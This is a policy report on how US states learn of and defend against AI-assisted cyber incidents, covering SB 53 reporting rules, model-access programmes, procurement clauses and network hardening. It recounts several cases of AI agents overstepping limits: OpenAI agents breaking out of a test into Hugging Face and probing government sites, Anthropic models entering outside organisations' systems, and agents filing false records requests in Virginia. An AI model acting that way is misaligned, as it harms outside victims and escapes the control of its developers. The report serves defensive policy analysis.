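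Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a state hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. About 700 agents took part in it, but no deaths or injuries are known and nothing suggests that the damage came near $1 billion.

The rule on deception more plausibly covers the episode. It excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer, and OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or attack another company, according to KQED. But breaking through a technical barrier is not necessarily deceptive, and OpenAI could deny that the episode showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Snow's reading is reasonable, but a court might disagree. No report to the state is known, and the public learned of OpenAI's role from OpenAI.

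Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had entered the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* lists this among several incidents that did not trigger SB 53, though the Politico report it relies on seems to be about OpenAI. The conclusion is probably right for Anthropic too, because no injuries are known and the models may not have deceived Anthropic if the fault lay in how people set up the tests. Anthropic is not known to have reported the intrusions to California. It is unclear whether the three organisations had noticed them before Anthropic did.

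In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had probed US government sites during the summer, according to the Associated Press. Probing a site means looking for ways in, which does not by itself cause the harm that most of SB 53's definition of a reportable incident requires. OpenAI would have had to report the probing only if the agents had also deceived the company in a way that showed a higher catastrophic risk, and the public account does not establish that they did. No report is known, and it is unclear whether the agencies noticed the activity before OpenAI told them or the public. Even if the agents had probed a state's own website, SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to tell that state.

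In September, Anthropic told Virginia's education department that three of the public records requests it had received came from the company's AI agents, according to WVTF's *Anthropic AI agents submitted records requests to Virginia's education department*. The department had fulfilled none of the three. Staff had already noticed an influx of nonsensical or incomplete messages over several months, but they did not connect these three to Anthropic's agents until the company notified them.

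California's SB 53 almost certainly did not require a report, because the statute covers deception of the developer. The requests were false, but any deception targeted a Virginia agency. There is no known report to California. Virginia has no comparable law, so Anthropic's notice seems to have been voluntary.

Governor Abigail Spanberger made the case public in October, when she ordered a statewide cybersecurity plan. She said no sensitive information appeared to have been accessed, but she was still concerned about future risks. The state's IT agency did not consider the requests an attempt to overwhelm the website. Aaron Martin, a data scientist at the University of Virginia, found the official accounts too vague to explain what the agents were trying to do. He suggested that the event might be a "nothing burger" that required little more than a review of identity checks. The known facts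 support his view, although it is unclear from them why the agents filed the requests.

Companies' reports to California are confidential, so the lack of known reports is weak evidence about what they told the state. The Hugging Face incident is the clearest case, because a responsible official has said publicly that the law did not require a report. The incident could still affect OpenAI's quarterly summaries to Cal OES, but those may arrive months after a break-in.

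### Other channels

Breach-notification laws in all fifty states require organisations to notify residents when certain personal information is compromised, and many also require notice to the attorney general. In California, a business must generally notify residents within 30 days of discovering a breach, and must send the attorney general a copy of the notice if more than 500 residents are affected. These laws apply whether the intruder is a person or an AI agent. But they place the duty on the organisation that held the data, and an attack that shuts down ambulance dispatch without exposing personal records may not trigger them.

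Some states also require public bodies to report cyber incidents to a state centre. In Virginia, they must report incidents that threaten the state's data or could cause major disruption within 24 hours. Three unsuccessful records requests would probably not qualify.

**CIRCIA.** Once a final rule takes effect, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 will require certain organisations to report substantial incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The rule CISA proposed in 2024 would cover many larger companies in critical sectors, as well as governments serving at least 50,000 people. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026. The rule was still a proposal at the start of 2026, so a state should confirm that a final version is in force before relying on it.

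Even after CIRCIA's reporting rule takes effect, it will give states only some of the information they need about AI cyber incidents. The rule requires the victim to report, but the victim may not know that an AI agent was responsible. Reports go to CISA, and states are not guaranteed prompt copies. The rule may also not cover a small town or water system.

**Voluntary notice and public reporting.** A developer can contact the affected body directly, as Anthropic did in Virginia. This can be faster than a report that passes through another state's emergency office, and the recipient can ask the developer questions. But the developer decides whether to give notice, what to disclose and which affected states to tell. In June Anthropic agreed, as part of its settlement with the Commerce Department, to report malicious activity, but the agreement is not known to give states a right to that information.

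States sometimes learn of incidents from the news. In its April bulletin on Claude Mythos, Cal-CSIC mentioned that three people had gained unauthorised access to the restricted model through a vendor's systems, citing open-source reporting and a Reuters story. Anthropic said it had revoked the access. The bulletin does not mention a report from Anthropic under SB 53, and the law would not have required one just because outsiders had used the model without reaching its weights or injuring anyone.

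The bulletin also urged public bodies to sign up for Cal-CSIC's alerts. Cal OES pays for California's state, local and tribal bodies to join the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which sends threat warnings to governments. Both centers can pass on a warning quickly, but only after someone has noticed the incident and reported it to them.

### What nobody has to report

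The most serious gap concerns stolen weights. If thieves copied a frontier model that could find and exploit zero-days, none of the three state laws would treat the theft alone as a critical safety incident. A report would be due only after the theft resulted in death, injury or catastrophic harm, and by then the thieves might have used the model for months. Breach-notification laws would not cover the theft, because model weights are not residents' personal information. SB 53's whistleblower chapter defines "critical safety incident" more broadly, to include weight thefts that result in property damage, but that definition does not apply to incident reports.

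Reporting laws can also fail to cover a break-in by an AI agent if it injures nobody and exposes no personal data. The AI company may know which model was responsible but have no duty to tell anyone, while the victim knows only that somebody entered its network. If CIRCIA doesn't cover the victim either, the state may not hear from the company or the victim.

Another gap is that the cyber part of the definition of catastrophic risk excludes attacks directed by people. If a developer detects that a criminal has used its model to shut down a county's systems, the state frontier laws do not require it to report the attack. The county may have to report it to its own state, but might never learn that AI was involved. That makes it harder for officials to tell how common AI-assisted attacks are, or whether AI explains an increase in attacks.

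Smaller and foreign models also make it harder for states to learn of incidents. California and Illinois encourage, but do not require, frontier developers to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold. The developer of an open-weight model may be unable to see how criminals use it.

### How much more should companies report?

Broader reporting would give states a chance to act before an incident injures anyone. If an agent has broken into one organisation, a state may be able to warn others that use the same software. Reports of smaller incidents would also reveal patterns that no single victim can see. The California legislature found that timely reporting helps authorities follow "ongoing and emerging risks", but its definition of a reportable incident excludes most events that would provide an early warning.

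A duty to report every incident would overwhelm the staff who read the reports, and in a small state office a serious report could wait while they sorted through the rest. Virginia's education department dealt with three false requests without releasing any records, and a formal report on each would have added little. A badly written rule might also count the Hugging Face attack as 700 incidents, one for each agent.

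Incident reports could also leak. A detailed report might describe a flaw that the vendor has not yet patched, and an office that collected many such reports would be an attractive target for hackers. Exemptions from public records laws block requests for the reports but do not prevent their theft. California reduces this risk by asking only for a short description, which is less useful for defending other networks.

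A better rule would require developers to report, regardless of the damage, whenever they learn that their agent has entered an outside system without permission or that someone has stolen a frontier model's weights. Within 72 hours, the developer would tell the affected organisation and its state's cyber centre which model was involved, when the incident happened and whether it was continuing. The developer would send technical details to the victim and the software vendor first, and to the state when it needed them to warn others. Developers could report failed attempts as totals in their quarterly summaries.

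This rule would have covered Hugging Face and the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered. It would have covered the government websites only if OpenAI's agents got in, and reporting the Virginia requests would have remained voluntary. States would still receive some reports about harmless break-ins, but far fewer than if every failed attempt had to be reported.

New York's office might be able to expand incident reporting through its own rules, though a developer could object that the legislature deliberately limited reports to four categories. California would probably need to amend SB 53 to do the same. The annual review described in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* covers which models and developers the law should regulate, but not the definition of a critical safety incident.

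A month after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI publicly asked California to strengthen SB 53, which makes the law politically easier to strengthen. Fortune (2026) connected the request to the attack. On 4 September Scott Wiener, the California senator who wrote SB 53, joined legislators from New York and Illinois in asking AI companies to form an industry-wide safety pact, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact to protect* (2026). Such a pact could include a promise to notify affected organisations and states, and could take effect before the three legislatures could amend their laws, but a company could abandon it at any time.

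## States as customers of AI companies

A state that cannot order a developer to share a model or a warning can still bargain for both as a customer. It can ask for early access to restricted models so that its staff can find flaws before attackers do, though developers decide who gets access. It can also put security terms in its contracts with AI developers and with the many companies that sell it ordinary software, and it writes many of those terms itself.

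### Access to restricted models

In May 2026, senior security officials from more than a dozen states wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, urgently seeking a place in the projects that test new models' cyber abilities, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). Anthropic had by then given selected companies access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. The same month, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer wrote to the Homeland Security secretary to complain about "the lack of an effective plan" to coordinate with state and local governments (Senate Democrats, 2026).

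President Trump's June order on new models tells the Homeland Security secretary, whose department includes CISA, to "facilitate access to cybersecurity tools and services" for state and local governments and for operators of critical infrastructure, as Jenkins reported. Those tools can include restricted models, but developers do not have to give access to anyone the department recommends. CISA was also poorly placed to help at first. *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 17 June that the agency had received full access to Mythos Preview only about a week earlier and still lacked clear guidance from the White House. No state is known to have obtained a restricted model through this clause.

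In June, Anthropic launched a programme offering state, local, tribal and territorial governments up to $15 million in credits for its models, with up to $100,000 for each smaller government, plus training and weekly technical support. The credits are almost certainly for publicly available models, not the restricted Mythos model named in the headline of GovTech's *Anthropic Offers States $100K in Credits to Test Mythos* (2026). StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* listed Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Security and Claude Code, all publicly available, and noted that Anthropic described the programme as distinct from Glasswing. Jenkins had also reported beforehand that the programme would use generally available models.

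GovTech reported that the programme has 100 places. The United States has roughly 90,000 local governments, so the programme could directly help only a tiny share of them. StateScoop named California and Texas among the first members.

In April OpenAI was working to give state governments access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its model that refuses fewer security tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). In May it opened a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber to defenders responsible for critical infrastructure. For its current programme, Daybreak, OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the intended use, the risks, and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more widely. It warns that approval is not automatic.

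Access became much easier in October, when Anthropic merged Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that government security teams can apply. Even the lowest of the three tiers now includes Mythos models, though with more safeguards than the higher tiers. The table is based on the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026).

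| Tier | Permitted work | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Investigating incidents, analysing malicious software, confirming and ranking flaws | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attempts to break into the organisation's own systems | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | High-risk tests of critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None; Anthropic reviews applicants with the US government |

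The tiers differ greatly in how much they block. Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 attempt ten simulated attacks, five times each. Under Defense Access, safeguards interrupted 46 of the 50 attempts and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, the model was never blocked and succeeded 34 times. A state can use the lowest tier for help investigating an intrusion, but it will probably need the next one to find out whether an attacker could take over its network.

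Some conditions will be hard for public bodies to meet. From 15 December 2026, even Defense Access requires phishing-resistant login and no longer allows long-lived passwords for software that connects to the model. An agency with weak basic security may therefore fail to qualify for a tool that could help it. By default, approval covers only an organisation's own systems. Anthropic requires separate approval for work on behalf of customers, and a state security centre that scanned county networks might need it. The centre should ask Anthropic before it promises the service to counties.

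Agencies should also apply before they need the model, because a two-day wait for approval is very long during an attack. Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model during the July break-in because the safeguards on American models blocked its investigation.

Governments can get discounts more easily than access to restricted AI capabilities. OpenAI has offered all state, local and tribal governments the terms of a new federal agreement, which waives a licence fee of $15 per user per month and halves the price of usage. The offer includes GPT-6 Astra and extra support for public cyber defenders, but agencies that accept it do not automatically gain admission to Daybreak.

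### From a finding to a repair

Reports of the results states have obtained so far come mostly from the companies. Anthropic told StateScoop that one state's security team had used its products to find more than 40 vulnerabilities within hours. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* reported Anthropic's claim that a state team used Claude to respond to a ransomware attack in eight minutes instead of the usual two to three days, and noted that nobody had independently verified the company's examples. Anthropic did not name the state in either claim, or say how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many the state repaired. In the ransomware claim, "respond" could mean anything from identifying the attack to restoring every system.

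At least four steps follow a scan. Staff first confirm each finding, since a model can mistake harmless code for a flaw. In its project to scan open-source software, Anthropic calls crashes or suspected flaws that nobody has yet checked "candidates". It uses outside security firms to check them and to privately notify the software's maintainers (Anthropic, 2026).

Staff then rank the confirmed flaws. A moderate flaw in a public tax portal may deserve attention before a severe one in a machine that few people can reach. The state can then write patches for software it owns, but it must report flaws in commercial products to the vendor and wait for a patch. Finally, staff test the patch and install it. Vaibhav Garg of Comcast listed much the same work at the Broadband Breakfast event and said many organisations lack the capacity for it.

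Suppose a scan flags 300 possible flaws and a small team confirms that 120 are real. At five repairs a week, the team needs 24 weeks to fix them. A better model that finds 60 more real flaws extends the work to 36 weeks, while hiring enough staff to double the repair rate cuts the original 24 weeks to 12. The longer list still has some value, because the team can fix the worst flaws first. If only six are both serious and reachable from the internet, the team can repair them in just over a week, provided someone knows the systems well enough to identify them.

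When Anthropic scanned open-source software itself, it reported flaws far faster than the software's owners fixed them. An article reposted on longform.social gives an early count, when 75 of 530 bugs had been patched. Anthropic explained that the usual 90 days for a private fix had not passed, some owners patch without announcing it, and the people who repair software were already overloaded. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier found the data in Anthropic's Glasswing report suspicious and criticised the company for withholding details. Five months into Glasswing, the security company VulnCheck could not match Anthropic's claim of 421 fixes to public records, although it considered AI tools very useful for finding flaws.

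By October, Anthropic had reported that Glasswing members found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026), the figures came from 33 reports by some of the members, who did not all classify flaws in the same way. The total may be too low, as Anthropic believes, and it shows how many vulnerabilities were found, not how many were fixed.

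Organisations can fix vulnerabilities quickly when they control the code. Greg Otto of CyberScoop reported that organisations had used Claude Security, which runs on a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. A state could do similar work on a benefits portal that its own programmers wrote, without waiting for admission to a restricted programme.

Demand for the strongest models is uneven among state and local governments. Officials from more than a dozen states asked for access, but Axios found that state and local bodies in general were not rushing to get it, because they could not put it to use. In some towns the person in charge of IT is also the school nurse. Teresa Carlson, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, said in September that some organisations were "not yet prepared" for the full capabilities and recommended that they start small,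 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government*. A state with a central security team can use a restricted model now, while a small town would gain more from somebody who installs patches.

### What a contract can require

Contracts are most useful for getting a vendor to fix its product, which a state cannot do itself. States can also use them to prepare for failures that state frontier AI laws do not cover. The deadlines in this table are examples.

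| Clause | What it could require | What the state gains |
|---|---|---|
| Software component list | A current list of all the components in a product, including free ones written by others | It can check quickly whether a newly discovered flaw affects it |
| Patch deadline | A fix for a critical flaw within seven days, or a workaround until one is ready | A remedy against a slow vendor |
| Incident notice | A report within 72 hours of any intrusion, even if no personal data leaked | Warning of attacks that breach-notification laws miss |
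| Limits on AI agents | A separate login, minimal permissions, full logs, and human approval before the agent deletes data or shuts down a service | Less damage from a mistaken or hijacked agent |
| Testing rights | Permission to test the product with AI tools and to share the results with other governments | Evidence that does not come from the vendor |

The first clause addresses a problem agencies faced in December 2021, when researchers revealed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free component that records a program's activity. Thousands of products contained it, and many customers had to ask each vendor whether theirs did. With a list of each product's components, known as a software bill of materials, customers could have answered much of that question themselves. But the vendor must keep the list current, and the agency needs software that can search it.

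Without testing rights in its vendor contracts, a state may be unable to use restricted models to test many of its own systems. Many agencies run their services on a vendor's computers, and Anthropic requires someone with authority over a system to approve each penetration test in advance. For a hosted service, that person may work for the vendor. Without permission in the contract, a state with Red Team Access could still be unable to test the system that pays its benefits.

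The clause on agents matters most when an AI system can change the state's systems or data as well as answer questions. An opinion article in GovTech urged public bodies to demand strict limits on agents' access to live systems, human review of destructive actions, independent backups and tested recovery plans. The state must do some of this itself, because a vendor's promise alone won't let it recover a deleted database.

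Clauses also need someone to enforce them. Many of the new state AI officer roles lack staff, funding and authority, according to a survey by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers reported in StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026). A patch deadline has little effect if nobody records when the vendor learned of a flaw. Payment terms can help, for example by letting the agency withhold part of the fee until the vendor delivers the fix.

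### How GovRAMP reviews suppliers

GovRAMP, a non-profit organisation formerly called StateRAMP, vets cloud products so that states don't each have to investigate every supplier. It adapts FedRAMP, the federal government's programme for approving cloud services. An independent assessor tests the supplier's product against security controls published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, such as those for logins, encryption, backups and incident response. GovRAMP's staff review the results, and a government sponsor or a committee of officials decides whether to authorise the product. The supplier then regularly submits evidence that it still meets the standard. GovRAMP publishes a list of products and their status, so a purchasing officer can check a product before signing a contract.

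Suppliers with federal approval can reuse much of their evidence. This helps large AI companies, including Anthropic, whose Claude for Government meets FedRAMP's "High" standard. Texas runs its own programme, TX-RAMP, which accepts GovRAMP and FedRAMP approvals.

A GovRAMP authorisation shows that a supplier protects its service and its customers' data reasonably well. It does not measure whether a model can write exploits or whether an agent will stay within its instructions. Periodic reports are also slow when attackers can produce an exploit in a day. A state still needs contract clauses on agents, urgent patches and incident notice.

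Several states have adopted rules for buying AI. Laws passed in Connecticut in 2023 and Maryland in 2024 require policies on how agencies buy and use it. California's purchasing rules require bidders to disclose any generative AI in what they offer, and a 2025 Texas law calls for an AI code of ethics and minimum standards for high-stakes systems in government. These rules deal more with discrimination, privacy and human oversight than with hacking. Some states, including Texas, New York and Virginia, also banned the Chinese company DeepSeek's app from government devices in early 2025 for security reasons.

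### How much one state's money can do

A state that bought licences for 100,000 employees at OpenAI's normal government price of $15 per employee a month would pay $18 million a year. That is less than 4% of the $500 million in revenue at which a developer counts as large under the state frontier laws, and a far smaller share of the leading companies' revenue. A state's threat to cancel its licences is unlikely to change how a company trains or releases its models.

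The same $18 million would matter a great deal to a company that sells case-management software mainly to state agencies. A state's security clauses are therefore likely to have more effect on its ordinary suppliers, whose products contain many of the flaws that attackers use. When a state buys AI through such a supplier or a cloud platform, it should make sure the clauses also bind the AI's developer. Otherwise, the reseller may promise things that only the developer can do.

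States have some bargaining power with developers, who want government customers for the prestige as well as the fees. In June California reached an agreement that lets state departments buy Claude at half price through a central purchasing programme. The California Department of Technology's announcement, *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026), says that cities and counties get the same price, with free training and technical help. It emphasises savings and better services, and no public account shows that California used the deal to obtain stronger security terms.

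States that bought licences jointly would have more money behind each request they make of AI companies. OpenAI puts the American public-sector workforce at about 23 million people, and licences for all of them at $15 a month each would cost about $4.1 billion a year. No purchasing group will ever include everyone, and OpenAI has waived the fee, but even a tenth of that sum is more than any single state is likely to spend on licences.

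States can already buy together through NASPO ValuePoint, the cooperative purchasing arm of the National Association of State Procurement Officials. One state runs the bidding and negotiates a master agreement, and others join by signing an addendum. If the master agreement contained the security clauses, a small state would get them without negotiating alone, and the vendor would have one set of terms to follow. The advantage shrinks if each state adds different terms in its addendum.

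A larger buyer does not always get a better price. The federal purchasing agreement that Anthropic announced on 27 October is open to state and local governments and gives them 40% off usage, according to Business Today. California had already obtained a 50% discount on its own, though the two deals cover somewhat different products, so the comparison is rough. Joint purchasing would probably improve security terms more than prices, because a vendor can meet a common patch deadline once for all the buyers.

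In May the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the federal government withhold contracts from developers whose models failed a security review, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. A state that copied the idea would have much less money to withhold, and would face more legal risk if the condition covered more than the product it was buying.

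### The risks of buying from a company the state regulates

California's attorney general is responsible for enforcing SB 53 against Anthropic, while the state's agencies buy Claude at a large discount. Nothing suggests that the discount has affected enforcement, but a state that depends on one developer may hesitate to bring a case that could damage the relationship. The state can reduce this risk by keeping enforcement lawyers out of purchasing decisions, publishing what it receives free or at a discount, and paying for any tool it could not easily do without.

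A state can also lose its supplier because of a dispute between other parties. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reported that when Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, more than a hundred technology and security executives protested that the federal government had "taken the best models away from defenders". In August, US senators warned in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that customers may avoid building American models into critical work if access can disappear suddenly. Anthropic also reserves the right to withdraw its cyber programme at its "sole discretion" if it sees a violation of its policies.

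A contract can require a company to give notice before it chooses to withdraw a model, but it cannot override an export control. States are better protected if they keep a second model ready and make sure that staff can do urgent work without either model. The June restrictions covered only the Mythos and Fable models, so a government using Opus 4.8 through Anthropic's new programme could have kept using it.

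**Vulnerability data.** A scan's list of flaws would be very useful to an attacker. Anthropic generally keeps data from members of its cyber programme to watch for misuse, though some customers are exempt. It may therefore hold a copy of a state's weaknesses, and a breach at one of its vendors has already let outsiders reach Mythos Preview. The contract should limit how long the company keeps the findings, who can see them and any use of them to train models. Anthropic is preparing a system that will let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control.

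**Public-records requests.** Residents have a legitimate interest in what their state buys, what it costs and whether it works. California and Texas exempt records that would reveal weaknesses in government computer systems, and many other states have similar exemptions. An agency may still have to argue that an exemption covers less obvious records, such as the instructions an employee typed into a model or a draft patch that reveals the flaw it fixes. Keeping technical findings in separate files from contracts and invoices can make this easier. The agency can also publish how many flaws each scan found and how many the agency repaired within 30 days, which would give other states better evidence than the companies' success stories.

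## Protecting state and local government systems

Most defences against an AI-assisted attack also work against an ordinary one, so a state can start on them without knowing what the next model will be able to do. In April 2026, California's threat centre, Cal-CSIC, sent public bodies a bulletin about Claude Mythos Preview, but none of its recommendations applies only to that model. The bulletin groups the recommendations into immediate actions, actions for the next 30 to 90 days, and longer-term work.

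In June, the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand gave similar advice in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). According to The Australia Today's *Cyber threats enter new era*, their priorities included exposing fewer systems, patching faster, dealing with outdated technology and rehearsing the response to an attack. They also warned that "breaches will occur", so the list has to cover what to do after an intruder gets in.

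### Which stage of an attack each measure interrupts

| Measure | Stage it interrupts | Cal-CSIC's timetable |
|---|---|---|
| Strong login checks, no default passwords | Entry with stolen or guessed passwords | Immediate |
| Taking administrators' pages off the public internet | Reconnaissance and entry | Immediate |
| Inventory of systems and software components | Reconnaissance, if the agency finds its neglected systems first | 30 to 90 days |
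| Faster patching | Entry and movement through known flaws | 30 to 90 days |
| Network separation | Movement from machine to machine | 30 to 90 days |
| Monitoring and response | Every stage after entry | Longer term |
| Tested backups | Lasting damage from encryption or deletion | Not listed |
| Identity checks on public portals | Fraud through false accounts and requests | Not listed |

**Logins.** Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password, and some kinds of proof are more secure than others. If an employee types a six-digit code into a fake login page, the attacker can enter it on the real site within seconds. A physical security key or a passkey (a credential stored on a phone or computer) works only with the web address for which the employee registered it, so a fake page gets nothing useful. In 2025, Idaho made these phishing-resistant methods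 mandatory for staff in its legislature, courts and elected officers' departments, according to *Emerging Trends in State Cyber Policy During the 2025 Legislative Session* (Pierson, 2025).

Security keys are cheap by the standards of government IT. A county with 500 employees would pay $30,000 to give each of them a $30 key and a spare, plus the cost of helping people who lose them. Older software that accepts only a password is a bigger expense, because the county must replace it or put a modern login system in front of it. Keys also do not stop an attacker who gets in through a software flaw.

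Administrators' accounts need extra care, and Cal-CSIC wants agencies to secure them immediately. If administrators read email from an ordinary account and use their privileged account only for tasks that need it, a successful phishing attack gives the attacker much less access.

**Inventory and patching.** An inventory records each machine and program, its version, who maintains it and whether outsiders can reach it. In October 2026, the Governor of Virginia's *October Releases* (2026) cited critical, decade-old flaws discovered that week in PHP, the programming language used by most of the world's websites. An agency with a current inventory could look up which of its sites used PHP instead of having to search for them while attackers were searching too.

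Cal-CSIC puts the inventory and faster patching in the same 30-to-90-day group. In practice, agencies have to list at least their internet-facing systems first, because they can't patch the ones they have forgotten. ARTEX, the hacking program in the FBI's November alert, is especially good at finding such systems.

A small office can't install every patch within hours, so a good rule is to start with flaws that outsiders can reach and that attackers are already using. CISA publishes a free catalogue of flaws that attackers have used, with repair deadlines for federal agencies. President Trump's June order on new models told CISA and White House officials to issue further binding directives within 30 days, according to Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026). These directives do not bind states, but a governor can adopt the same deadlines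 for state agencies. The catalogue's weakness is that it lists a flaw only after attackers have used it, and AI may shorten the time between the first attack and widespread attacks.

Patching quickly can also cause damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted emergency call centres in several states. An agency can reduce this risk by installing an urgent patch on a few machines first, waiting some hours before installing it on the rest, and keeping a way to undo it. If that is still too risky, the agency can block outside access to the system until it has tested the patch.

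**Separation and monitoring.** Network separation limits where an intruder can go. The server behind a licensing portal may need to reach only one database, so a firewall can block its connections to anything else, such as the payroll system. But dividing the network into sections did not stop OpenAI's two strongest models in the UK's Zero Energy simulation. The faster model typically took about 15 hours, which is long enough for a security team to intervene if someone is monitoring the network.

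Cal-CSIC lists better detection as longer-term work, probably because it takes people as well as software. Utah's chief information officer, Alan Fuller, told Jenkins that potential intruders scan the state's networks more than a billion times a day. The state uses an AI tool to look for suspicious activity in its traffic and server logs, but Fuller worries that this isn't enough.

An office staffed 40 hours a week leaves its systems unmonitored for the other 128. Some ARTEX attackers gained privileged access in under three hours, so one unmonitored night gives an attacker enough time. Monitoring staff therefore need permission to disconnect a machine without waiting for a manager. They also need a list of systems, such as ambulance dispatch servers, that they must not disconnect before phoning the people who depend on them.

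Cal-CSIC also asks agencies to examine how much they depend on managed service providers, companies that run IT for many customers. In August 2019, criminals used one provider's access to its customers' systems to infect more than 20 local governments in Texas with ransomware on the same day, largely bypassing the governments' own defences.

**Backups.** Cal-CSIC's timetable does not mention backups, although the length of a ransomware attack depends largely on them. At least one copy must be out of reach of an intruder with administrator privileges, either offline or in storage that blocks all deletions for a fixed period. Staff also need to practise restoring whole services in the right order, because payroll software, for example, is unusable until the system that checks employees' logins is running again. Even with backups, criminals may still threaten to publish stolen records.

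**Public portals.** An attacker who can open an account in someone else's name may not need to break into a portal. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, estimated that fraud cost unemployment insurance between $100 billion and $135 billion during the pandemic, before AI agents could file claims by themselves. Checks should be stricter where a false request could do more harm. For a public records request, like the false ones that Anthropic's agents sent to Virginia, a confirmed email address and a limit on the number of submissions may be enough. For a request to send someone's benefits to a new bank account, the agency should require proof of identity and send a notice to the old contact details. Strict checks also shut out eligible people who have no smartphone or driver's license, so an agency needs to offer them a way to prove their identity in person.

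### Nevada's 28-day recovery

Several of these defences failed in succession in Nevada in 2025. According to the state's after-action report, published that November, an employee looking for a system administration tool on 14 May downloaded a fake copy that contained malware. Security software removed the file on 26 June, but a hidden way back into the network remained. In August the intruder installed remote-control software, moved between machines and took the credentials of 26 accounts from a server that stored passwords. On 24 August, 102 days after the download, the intruder deleted backups and encrypted the servers that ran many state systems.

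The attack disrupted more than 60 state agencies. Nevada refused to pay a ransom and took 28 days to restore its services, recovering about 90% of the affected data. It spent about $1.3 million on outside specialists, which its insurance covered, and roughly $260,000 on 4,212 hours of staff overtime. Baltimore's 2019 attack cost far more, about $18 million. Nevada had bought insurance and lined up specialists beforehand, which probably helped. Its costs do not include residents' losses while they could not use state services.

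Nevada's account describes no use of AI by the attacker, so the case is not direct evidence about frontier models. Nevada did not find the hidden access in the 59 days between the removal of the malware in June and the encryption in August. An attacker working at the speed of the fastest ARTEX intrusions would have left the state only a few hours to find it. A backup that could not be deleted with the stolen passwords would have helped in either case.

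### Virginia's Executive Directive 6

Virginia's response to AI-related attacks starts with planning. Governor Abigail Spanberger signed Executive Directive 6 on 23 October 2026. Its title, listed in the Governor of Virginia's *Executive Actions* (2026), refers to cyber threats from AI and from "Recursive Self-Improvement Development", the use of AI systems to build better ones.

The directive gives the lead role to the secretary of public safety and homeland security, who must set up a Cyber Consortium. According to the Governor of Virginia, the consortium will bring together public safety leaders, emergency managers, state agencies, universities and companies. It must adopt two statewide plans, one for preventing and responding to cyberattacks and the other for hardening infrastructure, according to a Center Square report carried by Potomac Local.

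Virginia's AI Task Force, which Spanberger created in September, must separately send an independent team to review the privacy and security of the state's connected data systems. The task force and the secretary will also hold regular briefings with AI companies, researchers and regulators, and the state will compare its preparedness with that of other states. Ten days before the directive, a legislative review found gaps in Virginia's oversight of how its government uses AI.

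The directive sets no spending amount or completion date, Potomac Local reported. The nearest deadline is in an August executive order, which directs executive agencies to update their emergency plans by 31 December 2026, according to MeriTalk. That deadline does not apply to the consortium's two plans. A directive also can't appropriate money, so repairs that exceed existing budgets will have to wait for the General Assembly.

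The review team may be the most useful part because it can find specific weaknesses for agencies to fix. Its value depends on whether it is allowed to report bad news about the officials who appointed it, and whether anyone pays for the repairs. The consortium is harder to judge. Its announced members do not explicitly include counties and cities, which often have the weakest defenses, although some of the "public safety leaders" may come from them.

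California assigned more of the work to an existing body, the California Cybersecurity Integration Center (Cal-CSIC). On 10 August, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered it to set up an AI Cyber Defense Program to find flaws, harden networks and respond to incidents (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces new AI cyber defense program*, 2026). Every state agency must also name an AI cybersecurity officer. This makes responsibility clearer than a consortium would, but the announcement gives no budget either.

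### Commands, the National Guard and shared services

Texas has gone furthest in creating a separate institution with its own funding. A law signed in June 2025 established the Texas Cyber Command in San Antonio, and the legislature gave it about $135 million for its first two years. The command gathers intelligence on threats, runs a forensics laboratory and helps state and local bodies during attacks. It is taking over this work from the state's general IT department, and the law requires the transfer to be finished by the end of 2026.

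It is too early to tell what the command has achieved. One risk is that it separates security from the people who run the computers. The command may find a dangerous flaw in a benefits system, but the agency or its contractor still has to install the patch, and may have other priorities.

The National Guard is more of an emergency reserve. A governor can call Guard members to state active duty, under state command and at state expense. Governor Tim Walz of Minnesota did this in July 2025, when a cyberattack on Saint Paul was more than the city could handle alone. In 2026, the Virginia General Assembly passed *Militia state active duty; cyber-related support*, a bill that deals with calling up the militia for the same kind of help.

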